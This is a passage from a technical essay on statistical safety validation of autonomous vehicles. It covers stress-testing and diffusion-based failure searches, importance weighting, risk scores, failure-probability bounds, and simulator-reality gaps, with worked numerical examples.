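| Tree importance sampling | Must accept a chosen disturbance at each step | Known probability of each disturbance, from a limited set | A cost that is positive in many runs |

The method of Scher and colleagues, at least as published, requires noise that does not depend on the situation, so it cannot use the most realistic perception error models. Splitting can use these models easily because it only has to sample the next error.

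Saving a run so that it can be copied is harder with commercial software, because the tester must save the memory of the tracker and the planner as well as the positions of the vehicles, and a black box may not permit that. If the software is deterministic, the tester can instead replay the original noise from the start up to the point of copying and add fresh noise from there. Every continuation then takes as long as a full run, but the figure of 18 days for 32,400 truck simulations already includes that time.

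## Why finding failures is not estimating their cost

Importance sampling and splitting make failures common during a test, but they track how much more likely they have made failures and correct for this at the end. A failure search looks for noise trajectories that make the vehicle crash, without making this correction. The average cost of the crashes it finds can therefore be far from the average cost of crashes under the disturbance model.

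### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program controls the sensor errors. At each time step it picks a disturbance, the simulator moves on by one step, and the program receives a reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the method to find the most likely failure, which is the failing run with the highest value of

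p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × p(x₃ | s₃) × …

Methods that search for failures look for the most likely one because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any planner to avoid a collision.

The reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end of the run
- a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the run ends in a failure
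- a penalty if the run ends without a failure, which grows with the distance by which the vehicle missed one.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so the most likely failure scores higher than any other failure. The penalty guides the program towards crashes before it has found any, but it has to be large. In the braking example, the car crashes if it misjudges the distance by more than 5 m, and the log-density of an error X is −0.92 − X²/2. If the penalty is only the distance by which the car stops short, 5 − X, an error of 1 m scores −1.4 − 4 = −5.4, while a crash with an error just over 5 m scores −13.4. The program would select the run in which the car stops 4 m short. With an extra penalty of 1,000 for every safe run, it would select the crash.

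That crash has a cost of almost zero because the car barely touches the obstacle, while failing cars in the example have an average cost of 2.6 m²/s². Even a perfect stress test therefore gives the wrong cost given failure. Lee and colleagues state that their reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure. Once the program has found a crash, it only searches for more probable ones.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's perception of their positions and speeds. It found collisions by exploiting a weakness in the driving software, which ignored any pedestrian who was not yet in the road. An engineer can correct that rule without knowing how often it causes a crash.

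The method also works when the simulator does not expose its internal state. In one version by Lee and colleagues, the program chooses only the seed of the random number generator at each step. The simulator uses that seed to draw the disturbance and returns the disturbance's probability. Replaying the same sequence of seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Stress testing often keeps finding the same kind of failure, a problem called mode collapse. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) try to find a wider range of failures with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a process that gradually scrambles them. Here the examples are noise trajectories.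 The model takes a desired safety margin as input and generates a trajectory that should produce it.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw noise trajectories from the disturbance model p, simulate them and record their margins.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the lowest 30 or 50 per cent, lies below it, and train the diffusion model on the recorded runs.
3. Generate new trajectories, requesting margins between the threshold and failure, and simulate them to find their actual margins.
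4. Lower the threshold using the new runs, and retrain the model on the low-margin runs collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

This resembles the cross-entropy method, but the retraining uses no importance weights. The disturbance model p is used only in the first batch, so nothing corrects later trajectories if they drift away from the failures p would produce.

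Delecki and colleagues compared the generated failures with 1,000 failures they collected by Monte Carlo sampling. Their coverage score is the share of the Monte Carlo failures that have a generated failure nearby. The table shows two of their tests, both with noise in the system's observations.

| System | Failure probability | Diffusion sampling: runs that fail | Coverage | Stress testing: runs that fail | Coverage |
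|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 67% | 88% | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69% | 98% | 41% | 0.2% |

For the lunar lander, both methods made failures more than a million times as common as they are under the sensor noise. Stress testing produced failures more often than the other method but covered almost none of the ways the lander really fails.

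If a diffusion model reproduced the real failures in the right proportions, the average cost of its failures would equal the cost given failure, and no weights would be needed. High coverage is encouraging, but it does not show that the proportions are right. Calculating the expected cost would still require the failure probability, which the method does not estimate.

### The Stanford and Allstate risk score

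Moss and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to compare three driver models for the insurer Allstate. Two were simple traffic models, the Intelligent Driver Model and the Princeton model. The third used model predictive control, optimising its path a short time ahead and replanning at every step. The six scenarios were crossing an intersection, two kinds of turn at a T-junction, stopping on a highway, merging onto a highway, and meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The sensor noise was normally distributed, and the cost was the closing speed at impact.

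They then combined seven metrics into one risk score by plotting them on a radar chart and measuring the enclosed area. Four of the metrics describe the cost of the crashes: the mean, VaR, CVaR and the worst case. The other three describe the search: the share of runs that failed, how early the first failure appeared, and the likelihood of the most likely failure.

The mean, written E[Z], is an average over crashes only. At the intersection, for example, the predictive planner crashed in 1.54 per cent of runs, with a worst cost of 6.35 and a mean of 3.26. An average over all runs could not exceed 0.0154 × 6.35, or about 0.1. The CVaR also describes crashes only. With the example code's tail fraction of 0.2, it is the average cost of the worst fifth of the crashes the search found. Both figures weight every crash equally, however improbable its noise trajectory, so neither is an expected cost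 or a tail cost under the sensor noise.

The failure rate depends even more on the search. The table shows the share of runs in which the Intelligent Driver Model crashed. The middle column gives results for a tree search, which explores sequences of disturbances branch by branch. The last column gives results for a tree search that also uses a neural network already trained to cause crashes.

| Scenario | Random sampling | Tree search | Tree search with trained network |
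|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.54% | 34% | 99.3% |
| Head-on turn at a T-junction | 3.2% | 17% | 27% |
| Left turn at a T-junction | 10.6% | 75% | 99.7% |
| Stopping on a highway | 2.2% | 8.6% | 100% |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.16% | 10% | 99.96% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 18.9% | 70% | 99.9% |

Only random sampling estimates the failure probability. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the search's failure rate a "biased" probability of failure. At the intersection, the crashes in the final comparison had a mean cost of 1.35. If crashes under random sampling had the same mean cost, the expected cost per run would be the failure probability times that mean, 0.0054 × 1.35, or about 0.007. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the search may find crashes that are milder or more severe than usual.

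The ranking depends on the extra weight that Moss and colleagues gave to some metrics. They also published the result with equal weights.

| Driver model | Risk area, three metrics weighted by 10 | Risk area, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton model | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Predictive planner | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The predictive planner has the lowest risk with the weights and the highest without them. Moss and colleagues deliberately left it untuned so that one driver model would crash less often but at higher speeds, and they use the comparison to illustrate why users should control the weights. They write that the weight of 10 applies to the three search metrics, but the caption of the overall plot instead lists the mean cost, the highest likelihood and the ease of finding a failure.

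A weight of 10 can also raise the score by much more than a factor of 10. If straight lines join the points on the plot, the area consists of seven triangles, each with an area proportional to the product of two neighbouring metrics. Multiplying three neighbouring metrics by 10 makes two triangles 100 times as large and two others 10 times as large. Reordering the metrics around the circle would also change the score.

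With the weights, the predictive planner has the smallest risk area overall, even though it has the largest in four of the six scenarios.

With reliable failure probabilities, testers would not need such weights, because the expected cost already combines frequency and severity.

### Collisions with a commercial truck planner

The driver models in these studies were simple. In July 2026, researchers at Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics reported the first use of both search methods, stress testing and diffusion sampling, on a commercial planner. Warner and colleagues ran both on their cut-in scenario. Stress testing penalized each run without a collision by 5,000 plus 1,000 times the smallest distance to the other vehicle. They trained the stress-testing program for 1,000 runs and tested it on 300 more. Diffusion sampling started from 500 Monte Carlo trajectories and kept the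 30 per cent with the smallest distances.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average squared impact speed | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 165 m²/s² | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 115 m²/s² | −1,491 |

The searches were designed to find collisions, and they found some that 2,000 ordinary runs had missed. Excluding training, the computing cost per collision was about 2 cents for stress testing and 52 cents for diffusion sampling. The average squared speeds correspond to impacts at about 12.8 and 10.7 m/s, respectively.

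Neither percentage is the truck's failure probability. If the planner failed in 3.1 per cent of runs under the sensor noise, 2,000 Monte Carlo runs should have produced about 62 collisions, or about 1,900 at a failure rate of 94.6 per cent.

The training settings alone can greatly change these rates. Before the main test, Warner and colleagues varied the settings of the stress-testing program, using 300 runs for each combination. They kept the planner, scenario and noise the same, but the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced that share from 96 to 3 per cent. The average squared impact speed also varied, from 120 to 188 m²/s², so the severity depends partly on how the search was trained.

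Warner and colleagues describe both methods as importance sampling, but report neither importance weights nor a failure probability. Similarly, in *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) define failure probability as an average over the disturbance model, but instead report how much more often a vehicle failed when they aimed disturbances at situations in which it seemed uncertain.

The average impact speeds probably overstate the severity of the truck's ordinary failures, because they are unweighted and count likely and unlikely collisions equally. Warner and colleagues observed that severe collisions tended to be less likely than minor ones among those the two searches found.

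The 300 runs with diffusion sampling also contained ten near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash. Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 m/s², and they attribute the other five to the planner. This classification is questionable, because the braking required also rises when a planner brakes too late. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A planner that had braked a second earlier might have avoided some of the four collisions classified as unavoidable.

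### Why log-probabilities are hard to compare

The average log-probabilities, −1,491 for diffusion sampling and −2,870 for stress testing, may not show which method found more realistic failures. They are sums of log-densities over time steps, so they depend on the length of the run and the units of measurement. Taken at face value, the difference of about 1,380 would make a typical failure from diffusion sampling 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as one from stress testing.

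Suppose a sensor makes one error per time step, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. The log-density averages about −1.42 per step, so the average total is about −142 for a run of 100 steps and −284 for a run of 200 steps. The shorter run appears about e¹⁴² times as likely, although the noise in both runs is ordinary.

Measuring the errors in kilometres instead of metres makes each density 1,000 times as large, which adds 6.91 to its logarithm. The log densities then sum to +549 for 100 steps and +1,098 for 200, so the longer run now appears more likely. But changing the unit cannot change how often either run happens. The comparison fails because a density over 100 errors and a density over 200 errors have different units, like a length and an area.

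This matters for the truck because collisions end runs early. Warner and colleagues note that their log-probabilities cover the whole run for Monte Carlo, but only the steps up to the collision for the two searches. They still say that the failures from diffusion sampling are about as likely as Monte Carlo runs. If a short run has the same negative total log-probability as a long one, its noise is less likely per step on average.

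Comparing the two searches is fairer because both stop at the collision, but the comparison still depends on when the collisions happen. Irrelevant noise can also dominate the total. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network that chose the disturbances, and attributed much of the difference in likelihood to small errors from the tree search that added up over the run.

One metric in the Stanford and Allstate score, the highest likelihood of a failure, has the same problem. It is a density, so its plotted value depends on whether the position errors are in metres or centimetres. Importance weights avoid the problem because they divide one density by another for the same run, so the units cancel. Both densities can also omit any steps after the collision.

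### Recurring patterns in the noise

A list of several hundred crashes is hard to act on, so Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in the noise. They applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from stress testing. This method describes the noise trajectories as an average plus combinations of a few basic patterns, chosen to account for as much of the variation as possible.

Errors across the road followed a similar pattern in all these failures. Errors along the road varied more, and the first three components explained only 40 per cent of the variance. The largest values occurred just before the collision, which indicates that the planner is most sensitive to sensor errors then. Warner and colleagues sorted the components into three groups and converted each group back into a typical noise trajectory, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these trajectories caused a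 collision in every scenario they tested.

The patterns also showed a fault in the search. The noise had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but the program first shifted it unnecessarily to the right. An engineer who assumed that the whole pattern described the planner's weakness would wrongly include the shift to the right.

The three groups describe the failures that stress testing found, and their relative sizes do not measure how often each pattern would occur on the road. If the search had concentrated on one type of collision, the analysis would have divided that type into finer patterns and left out the rest.

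### What a failure search contributes

For engineers who want to fix faults, a search is more useful than a probability estimate because it produces a specific noise trajectory that they can replay. They can then change the software and check whether the crash still happens. Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it, and reported the near-collisions they found to the development team. Lee and colleagues also extended the method to compare two systems by running both in parallel and searching for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. This can reveal new faults after a software update.

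A search for failures can't establish that a system is safe. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed them. Fixing every crash the search finds doesn't show how far the failure probability has fallen either, because most of those crashes may be very unlikely.

Searches can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed for estimation by showing where to sample. In the braking example, the most likely failure is an error just above 5 m, which is a good centre for the proposal. A search that ignored likelihood might return an error of 10 m, and a proposal centred there would need about 200,000 times as many runs. This is a good reason to include log p in the reward even when the aim is to estimate a probability.

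For long noise trajectories, testers first have to remove errors that did not contribute to the crash. If a proposal shifts a normal error by m standard deviations and the shift has no effect on the outcome, the number of runs needed rises by a factor of about e^(m²). An unnecessary shift of half a standard deviation at each of 50 steps would multiply it by e^12.5, or about 270,000. The unnecessary shift to the right in the truck failures could increase the number of runs in the same way. Principal component analysis shows which time steps matter most, so it could help testers decide where to shift the noise.

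### Turning a search into an estimate

Unlike a search, an estimate requires a proposal distribution that has a known density and covers all the important ways to fail, as well as an importance weight for every failing run.

To see what the weights do in the braking example, suppose a search has led to a normal proposal distribution centred on 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. To remove chance from the comparison, take ten errors spaced evenly through this distribution instead of drawing them at random. Five are below 5 m and safe, and the other five cause crashes.

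| Error X | Cost (m²/s²) | Weight p(X)/q(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.13 m | 1.8 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.39 m | 5.5 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5.67 m | 9.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.04 m | 14.6 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.64 m | 23.0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Without weights, each crash counts for a fifth of the average, but with weights the mildest crash counts for 74 per cent and the most severe for 0.04 per cent. The weighted failure probability is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by ten, the number of runs. The expected cost is calculated the same way, but with each weight multiplied by the cost of its run.

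| Quantity | Without weights | With weights | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected cost (m²/s²) | 5.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cost given failure (m²/s²) | 10.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Average cost of the worst fifth of crashes (m²/s²) | 23.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Without weights, the expected cost estimated from the same five crashes is about seven million times too high; with weights, it is within 7 per cent of the true value. Ten random draws would usually do worse than the weighted estimate, with a relative error of about 75 per cent for the failure probability. In the last two rows, which correspond to the mean and CVaR that Moss and colleagues report, the unweighted figures are about four and three times too high, but they could be too low if a search oversampled mild crashes.

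The density q is known for only some searches. It is known when a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of each disturbance, as in one version by Koren and colleagues. With tree search, each run depends on the results of earlier runs, so the runs don't all come from a single distribution. A diffusion model builds each trajectory in many random steps, and computing the exact density would require integrating over all the ways to arrive at the same trajectory. Testers can avoid these difficulties by fitting a simpler distribution to the failures, freezing it, and drawing new runs from it for the estimate.

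Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, show how closely search and estimation can be connected. Let v(s) be the probability of eventually failing from situation s. If a disturbance x leads from s to s′, they sample it with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′)/v(s).

The weight at each step is then v(s)/v(s′). Multiplying these ratios over a failing run cancels every intermediate value and leaves only v at the start, because v is 1 at a failure. With the exact v, every run would fail and have a weight equal to the failure probability.

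In practice v has to be approximated, which Corso and colleagues did by dividing positions and speeds into 15 values each and working backwards from failures. They tested this on a car turning left in front of another, with disturbances to the other driver's speed and signals instead of sensor noise. The car crashed in 16.7 per cent of runs with their method, 5.0 per cent when all disturbances were equally likely, and 0.8 per cent with Monte Carlo sampling. Only the Monte Carlo figure estimates the failure probability without weighting. They used importance weights to train a network for a larger scenario, but left a precise estimate of the failure probability to future work.

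Weights cannot make up for failures that the search never found. In the earlier variant of the braking example with a truck close behind the car, the ten runs above would miss every rear-end collision, making the estimated failure probability about 14 times too low. Testers can reduce this risk by running several searches with different methods and starting points, then building the proposal from all the failures they find. If a new search finds another kind of crash and adding it to the proposal raises the estimate sharply, the earlier coverage was incomplete. If the estimate stays the same, the searches may have found everything important, or they may all have missed the same failures.

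## What the estimates say about whether testing was enough

A long series of runs without a failure cannot show that the failure probability is zero, but it does give an upper bound. If a planner fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance that all n runs end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. A planner with a higher failure probability would get through n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty, so testers can reject those higher values with 95 per cent confidence.

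For the 2,000 collision-free Monte Carlo runs of the commercial truck planner, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. It applies only to that cut-in scenario and that noise distribution. Warner and colleagues describe Monte Carlo simulation as one layer of a broader validation regime.

Observed failures raise the bound, as the table shows.

| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound | Bound for 2,000 runs |
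|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.15% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.24% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.31% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.53% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.85% |

To show that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, testers need 3 million runs without a failure. At 47 seconds per run, this takes about four and a half years on one machine, or $47,000 of cloud time. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10 per cent would take far more runs, 100 million. However, a planner with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁶ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3-million-run test. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 28 times lower than the bound.

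The rule assumes that testers draw the noise from the disturbance model p. If they draw it from a proposal distribution q, 300 runs without a failure show only that failures have a probability below 1 per cent under q. If q makes every failing noise trajectory at least 1,000 times as likely as p does, the bound under p is 1,000 times lower. But testers who have never seen a failure cannot know whether q does this, so certified upper bounds need extra assumptions about which noise trajectories can cause failures.

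### Road miles

The same calculation explains why road testing alone takes so long. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) puts the distance required at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, an estimate taken from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

Recent figures lead to a similar result. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA (2026), estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

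3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

without a single death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. The distance grows as human driving becomes safer. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99, which would require about 300 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than bounding it. Estimating it to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.7 billion miles at the 2025 rate. If autonomous vehicles caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing that they were safer.

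Testing for less severe events takes fewer miles because they happen more often. A table by Gavin in *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* lists one police-reported crash per 573,000 miles for large trucks in the United States in 2016. A truck fleet could show that it matches that rate with about 1.7 million crash-free miles. This would be weak evidence about deaths, because a system with few minor crashes can still have too many severe ones.

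### From one scenario to overall risk

A simulated failure probability refers to one scenario. Turning it into a claim about driving takes three more steps:

1. Multiply the failure probability pᵢ of each scenario by fᵢ, the number of times per mile that the vehicle meets it.
2. Add up the results for all scenarios.
3. Compare the total with a target.

The collision rate per mile is Σ fᵢpᵢ. If the target is for injuries, testers replace pᵢ with the expected number of injuries per run.

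In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) replace fᵢ in the same sum with each scenario's share of all encounters. They call the result the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. The distribution of scenarios in real operation is called the operational profile. They note that most statistical work on vehicle safety has instead dealt with miles driven or a few selected scenarios.

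Norden and colleagues converted a simulated failure probability into a rate per mile for OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They randomised the traffic and weather on a simulated highway instead of adding sensor noise, and counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds at about 20 m/s and so covered about 200 m, which gives roughly one failure per 1,250 miles.

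This conversion assumes that all driving consists of such 200 m stretches, each with five other vehicles around the car. Real highways also have long empty stretches, so the figure of one failure per 1,250 miles applies to ordinary driving only if the simulated traffic was typical. The reference value comes from about 160,000 Monte Carlo runs. At a rate of one failure in 10,000 runs, about 16 would fail, and sampling error alone would put the rate anywhere between one failure per 770 miles and one per 2,200 miles.

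The following example shows how errors add up along the chain. Suppose a truck operator has recorded 100,000 miles of driving and wants to show a rate of at most 10 collisions per 100 million miles. Simulation has estimated the failure probability in each of three scenarios with a relative error of 10 per cent.

| Scenario | Times met in recordings | Failure probability | Collisions per 100 million miles | Standard error |
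|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 5,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Object falls from the vehicle ahead | 4 | 10⁻³ | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The total of 5.5 is below the target, but the operator cannot yet claim to have met it. Four falling objects in 100,000 miles are compatible with a true frequency of up to 9.2, at 95 per cent confidence, which would raise the total to 10.7.

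Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the estimate of how often objects fall, so more simulation would barely reduce it. Four times as many runs would halve the error of every failure probability but still leave the standard error of the total at 2.0. Recording four times as many miles would roughly halve that standard error. If the operator then counted 16 falling objects, the upper bound on the total would drop to about 7.6, which meets the target.

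The table leaves out errors in the noise distribution, which can matter more than anything it includes. In the braking example, a 10 per cent error in the standard deviation multiplied the failure probability by almost ten.

Testers can also use an upper bound for each link instead of a best estimate. For the falling object, the upper bounds are 9.2 encounters per 100,000 miles and a failure probability of 1.16 × 10⁻³. Multiplying them gives 10.7 collisions per 100 million miles, compared with 4.0 from the best estimates. If each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. With many links, the product of the bounds becomes very pessimistic, but it shows how little the data rule out.

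### Scenarios that nobody tested

The sum Σ fᵢpᵢ includes only the scenarios on the tester's list, so it omits collisions in any others. By the 3/n rule, a situation that never occurs in 100,000 recorded miles could still occur at a rate of up to three times per 100,000 miles. If the truck crashed in 1 per cent of these encounters, they would add 30 collisions per 100 million miles, three times the operator's target.

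Testers can measure how complete the list of scenarios is by drawing situations at random from recorded drives and checking whether each one matches a scenario on the list. If 3,000 out of 3,000 match, at most 0.1 per cent of situations lie outside the list. Testers can then assume a pessimistic failure probability for those situations. The check requires recordings from the places and seasons in which the vehicle will operate. Zhao and colleagues add that the operational profile changes over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks.

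### When to stop testing

Developers sometimes use coverage to decide when to stop testing. Coverage is the share of possible combinations of speeds, gaps, weather and other parameters that their tests have included. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not convert into residual risk, the failure probability that remains after testing. Coverage also depends on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide continuous quantities such as speed. They argue that the stopping rule should be based on the residual risk assessors are willing to accept.

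If assessors accept one failure in 10,000 randomly drawn scenarios, testers can stop after 30,000 scenarios without a failure, or after about 47,000 with one. They have to choose between these plans in advance. If they first aim for 30,000 clean scenarios and continue to 47,000 only if exactly one fails, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, because it has two chances to pass.

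Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed. Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from partial beliefs about the system, such as 90 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below some value. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with these beliefs gives the most pessimistic result. They acknowledge that finding justified beliefs about an autonomous vehicle is an open problem.

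Testing also reduces risk when engineers fix the faults it reveals, but the number of faults fixed is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may do less for safety than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

To compare testing strategies, they adapt a model from software engineering. A vehicle has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. If a test reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely. After t scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile, the expected failure probability is

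q(1 − q)ᵗ.

Scenario-based testing instead divides the tests among scenario types. If each of the tᵢ tests of type i reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is q times the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all types.

Suppose a fault with q = 10⁻⁴ occurs in only one of 100 scenario types, and the budget is 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests of each type. The result depends on how common the affected type is on the road.

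| Share of the affected type in real driving | Chance that one test of this type reveals the fault | Expected failure probability, random testing | Expected failure probability, scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Scenario-based testing is much better at removing faults in unusual situations, while random testing is better at removing faults in common ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither is always better. In their last sentence on the common case, they say scenario-based testing gives the lower failure probability, but this must be a slip, because their formula implies the opposite.

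The same model applies to searches that use sensor noise to find failures. A good search makes dᵢ far larger than random noise would, which makes it valuable for debugging. If the search can never trigger a fault, dᵢ is zero for that fault, and no amount of testing changes the risk from it. The model also assumes that a fix always works and never introduces a new fault, which is optimistic.

### When the simulator differs from the road

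Sampling methods can remove the error from having too few runs, but not the error from a wrong simulator. Norden and colleagues point out that even an unbiased estimate is unbiased only for the simulated world. Their simulator had no radar, although most cars with OpenPilot use one alongside the camera, and a car with radar might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. They also left out the system that monitors the driver's attention.

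Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether simulated and real failure rates agree. A simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε with a confidence above 1 − α. They divide the difference into three parts:

- the sampling error of the simulation, which shrinks with more runs
- the sampling error of the road test, which shrinks with more driving
- the bias, or the gap between the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, which shrinks only if engineers improve the simulator.

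Their example uses invented figures, near misses as failures, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95 per cent:

1. The road test has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4 per cent), and the simulation has 45 in 2,000 (2.25 per cent). The confidence that they agree within the tolerance is 83 per cent, so the simulator fails.
2. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses, the confidence rises to 91 per cent, which is still too low.
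3. Engineers improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and the confidence just exceeds 95 per cent.
4. The approved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and produces 1,415 near misses. This gives a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.7 to 3.0 per cent.

Confidence rose in the second step mainly because the simulated rate was higher, at 2.55 per cent instead of 2.25 per cent. If the rate had stayed the same, doubling the runs would have raised confidence only from 83 to 84 per cent, because most of the sampling error came from the road test.

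The narrow interval in the last step describes only the near-miss rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a near-miss rate on the road of about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, and running 50,000 simulations does not narrow that range. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is more than half the measured road rate, so a simulator could pass while substantially underestimating the danger.

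The test is much weaker for rare failures. If a vehicle crashes once in a million encounters, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash. A simulator in which the probability is one in a billion will show none either, so the two observed rates match and the simulator passes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining the statistics with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, but they leave the details to future work.

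Comparing simulated and real rates of rare crashes directly would defeat the purpose of simulation, because it would take as many real encounters as Monte Carlo sampling takes runs. Testers can instead check quantities they can measure in a reasonable time, such as braking distances on a test track, recorded perception errors and the frequency of near misses. They then have to assume that a simulator that reproduces these accurately also reproduces crashes accurately. This is plausible if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, but not if they have different causes, such as a fault that appears only after a long series of missed detections.

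Checking components one at a time can miss failures caused by how they interact. In one simulated OpenPilot crash, low sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner did not respond cautiously and accelerated into the car. A test that adds noise to the reported position but leaves the reported uncertainty unchanged could miss this weakness.

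Neither the OpenPilot study nor the truck study measures how well simulated failure rates match real ones. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality. Norden and colleagues could compare their result only with disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Comma AI had claimed one disengagement per hour, or about one per 45 miles at the simulated speed, which is 28 times the simulated failure rate. Many disengagements happen when no crash would have followed, and manufacturers do not publish their definitions of a disengagement, so this difference does not show whether the simulation underestimated or overestimated the real failure rate. In 2018, other companies claimed between one disengagement per 1,000 miles (Nuro) and one per 11,000 miles (Waymo).

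Norden and colleagues still call road testing the gold standard, despite its cost and danger. They recommend using it to confirm simulation results rather than replace them.

### Software updates

An estimate applies to the software version that was tested. Most statistical models of road testing assume a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons this assumption can fail. If a company updates its software every month, a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph covers about 1.8 million miles with each version. Even if there are no deaths in those miles, the test shows only that the version's death rate is below about 160 per 100 million miles, which is roughly 150 times the human rate.

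Simulation can keep up with software updates if each estimate takes few enough runs. Norden and colleagues want testing to match the pace of development, which could mean testing daily. They warn against reusing a fixed set of test cases, because developers may end up tuning the software to pass them. Reusing an old proposal distribution is similarly risky, because it concentrates on the ways the old version failed. It can miss a new fault and give a low estimate with a small apparent error. Running a fresh failure search after each update reduces this risk.

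After an update, engineers can carry over part of the earlier evidence if they can justify high confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues refer to existing statistical models for making this argument. The confidence needs evidence of its own, because a small change to a planner can alter its behaviour in many scenarios.

### Ranking versions and certifying a level

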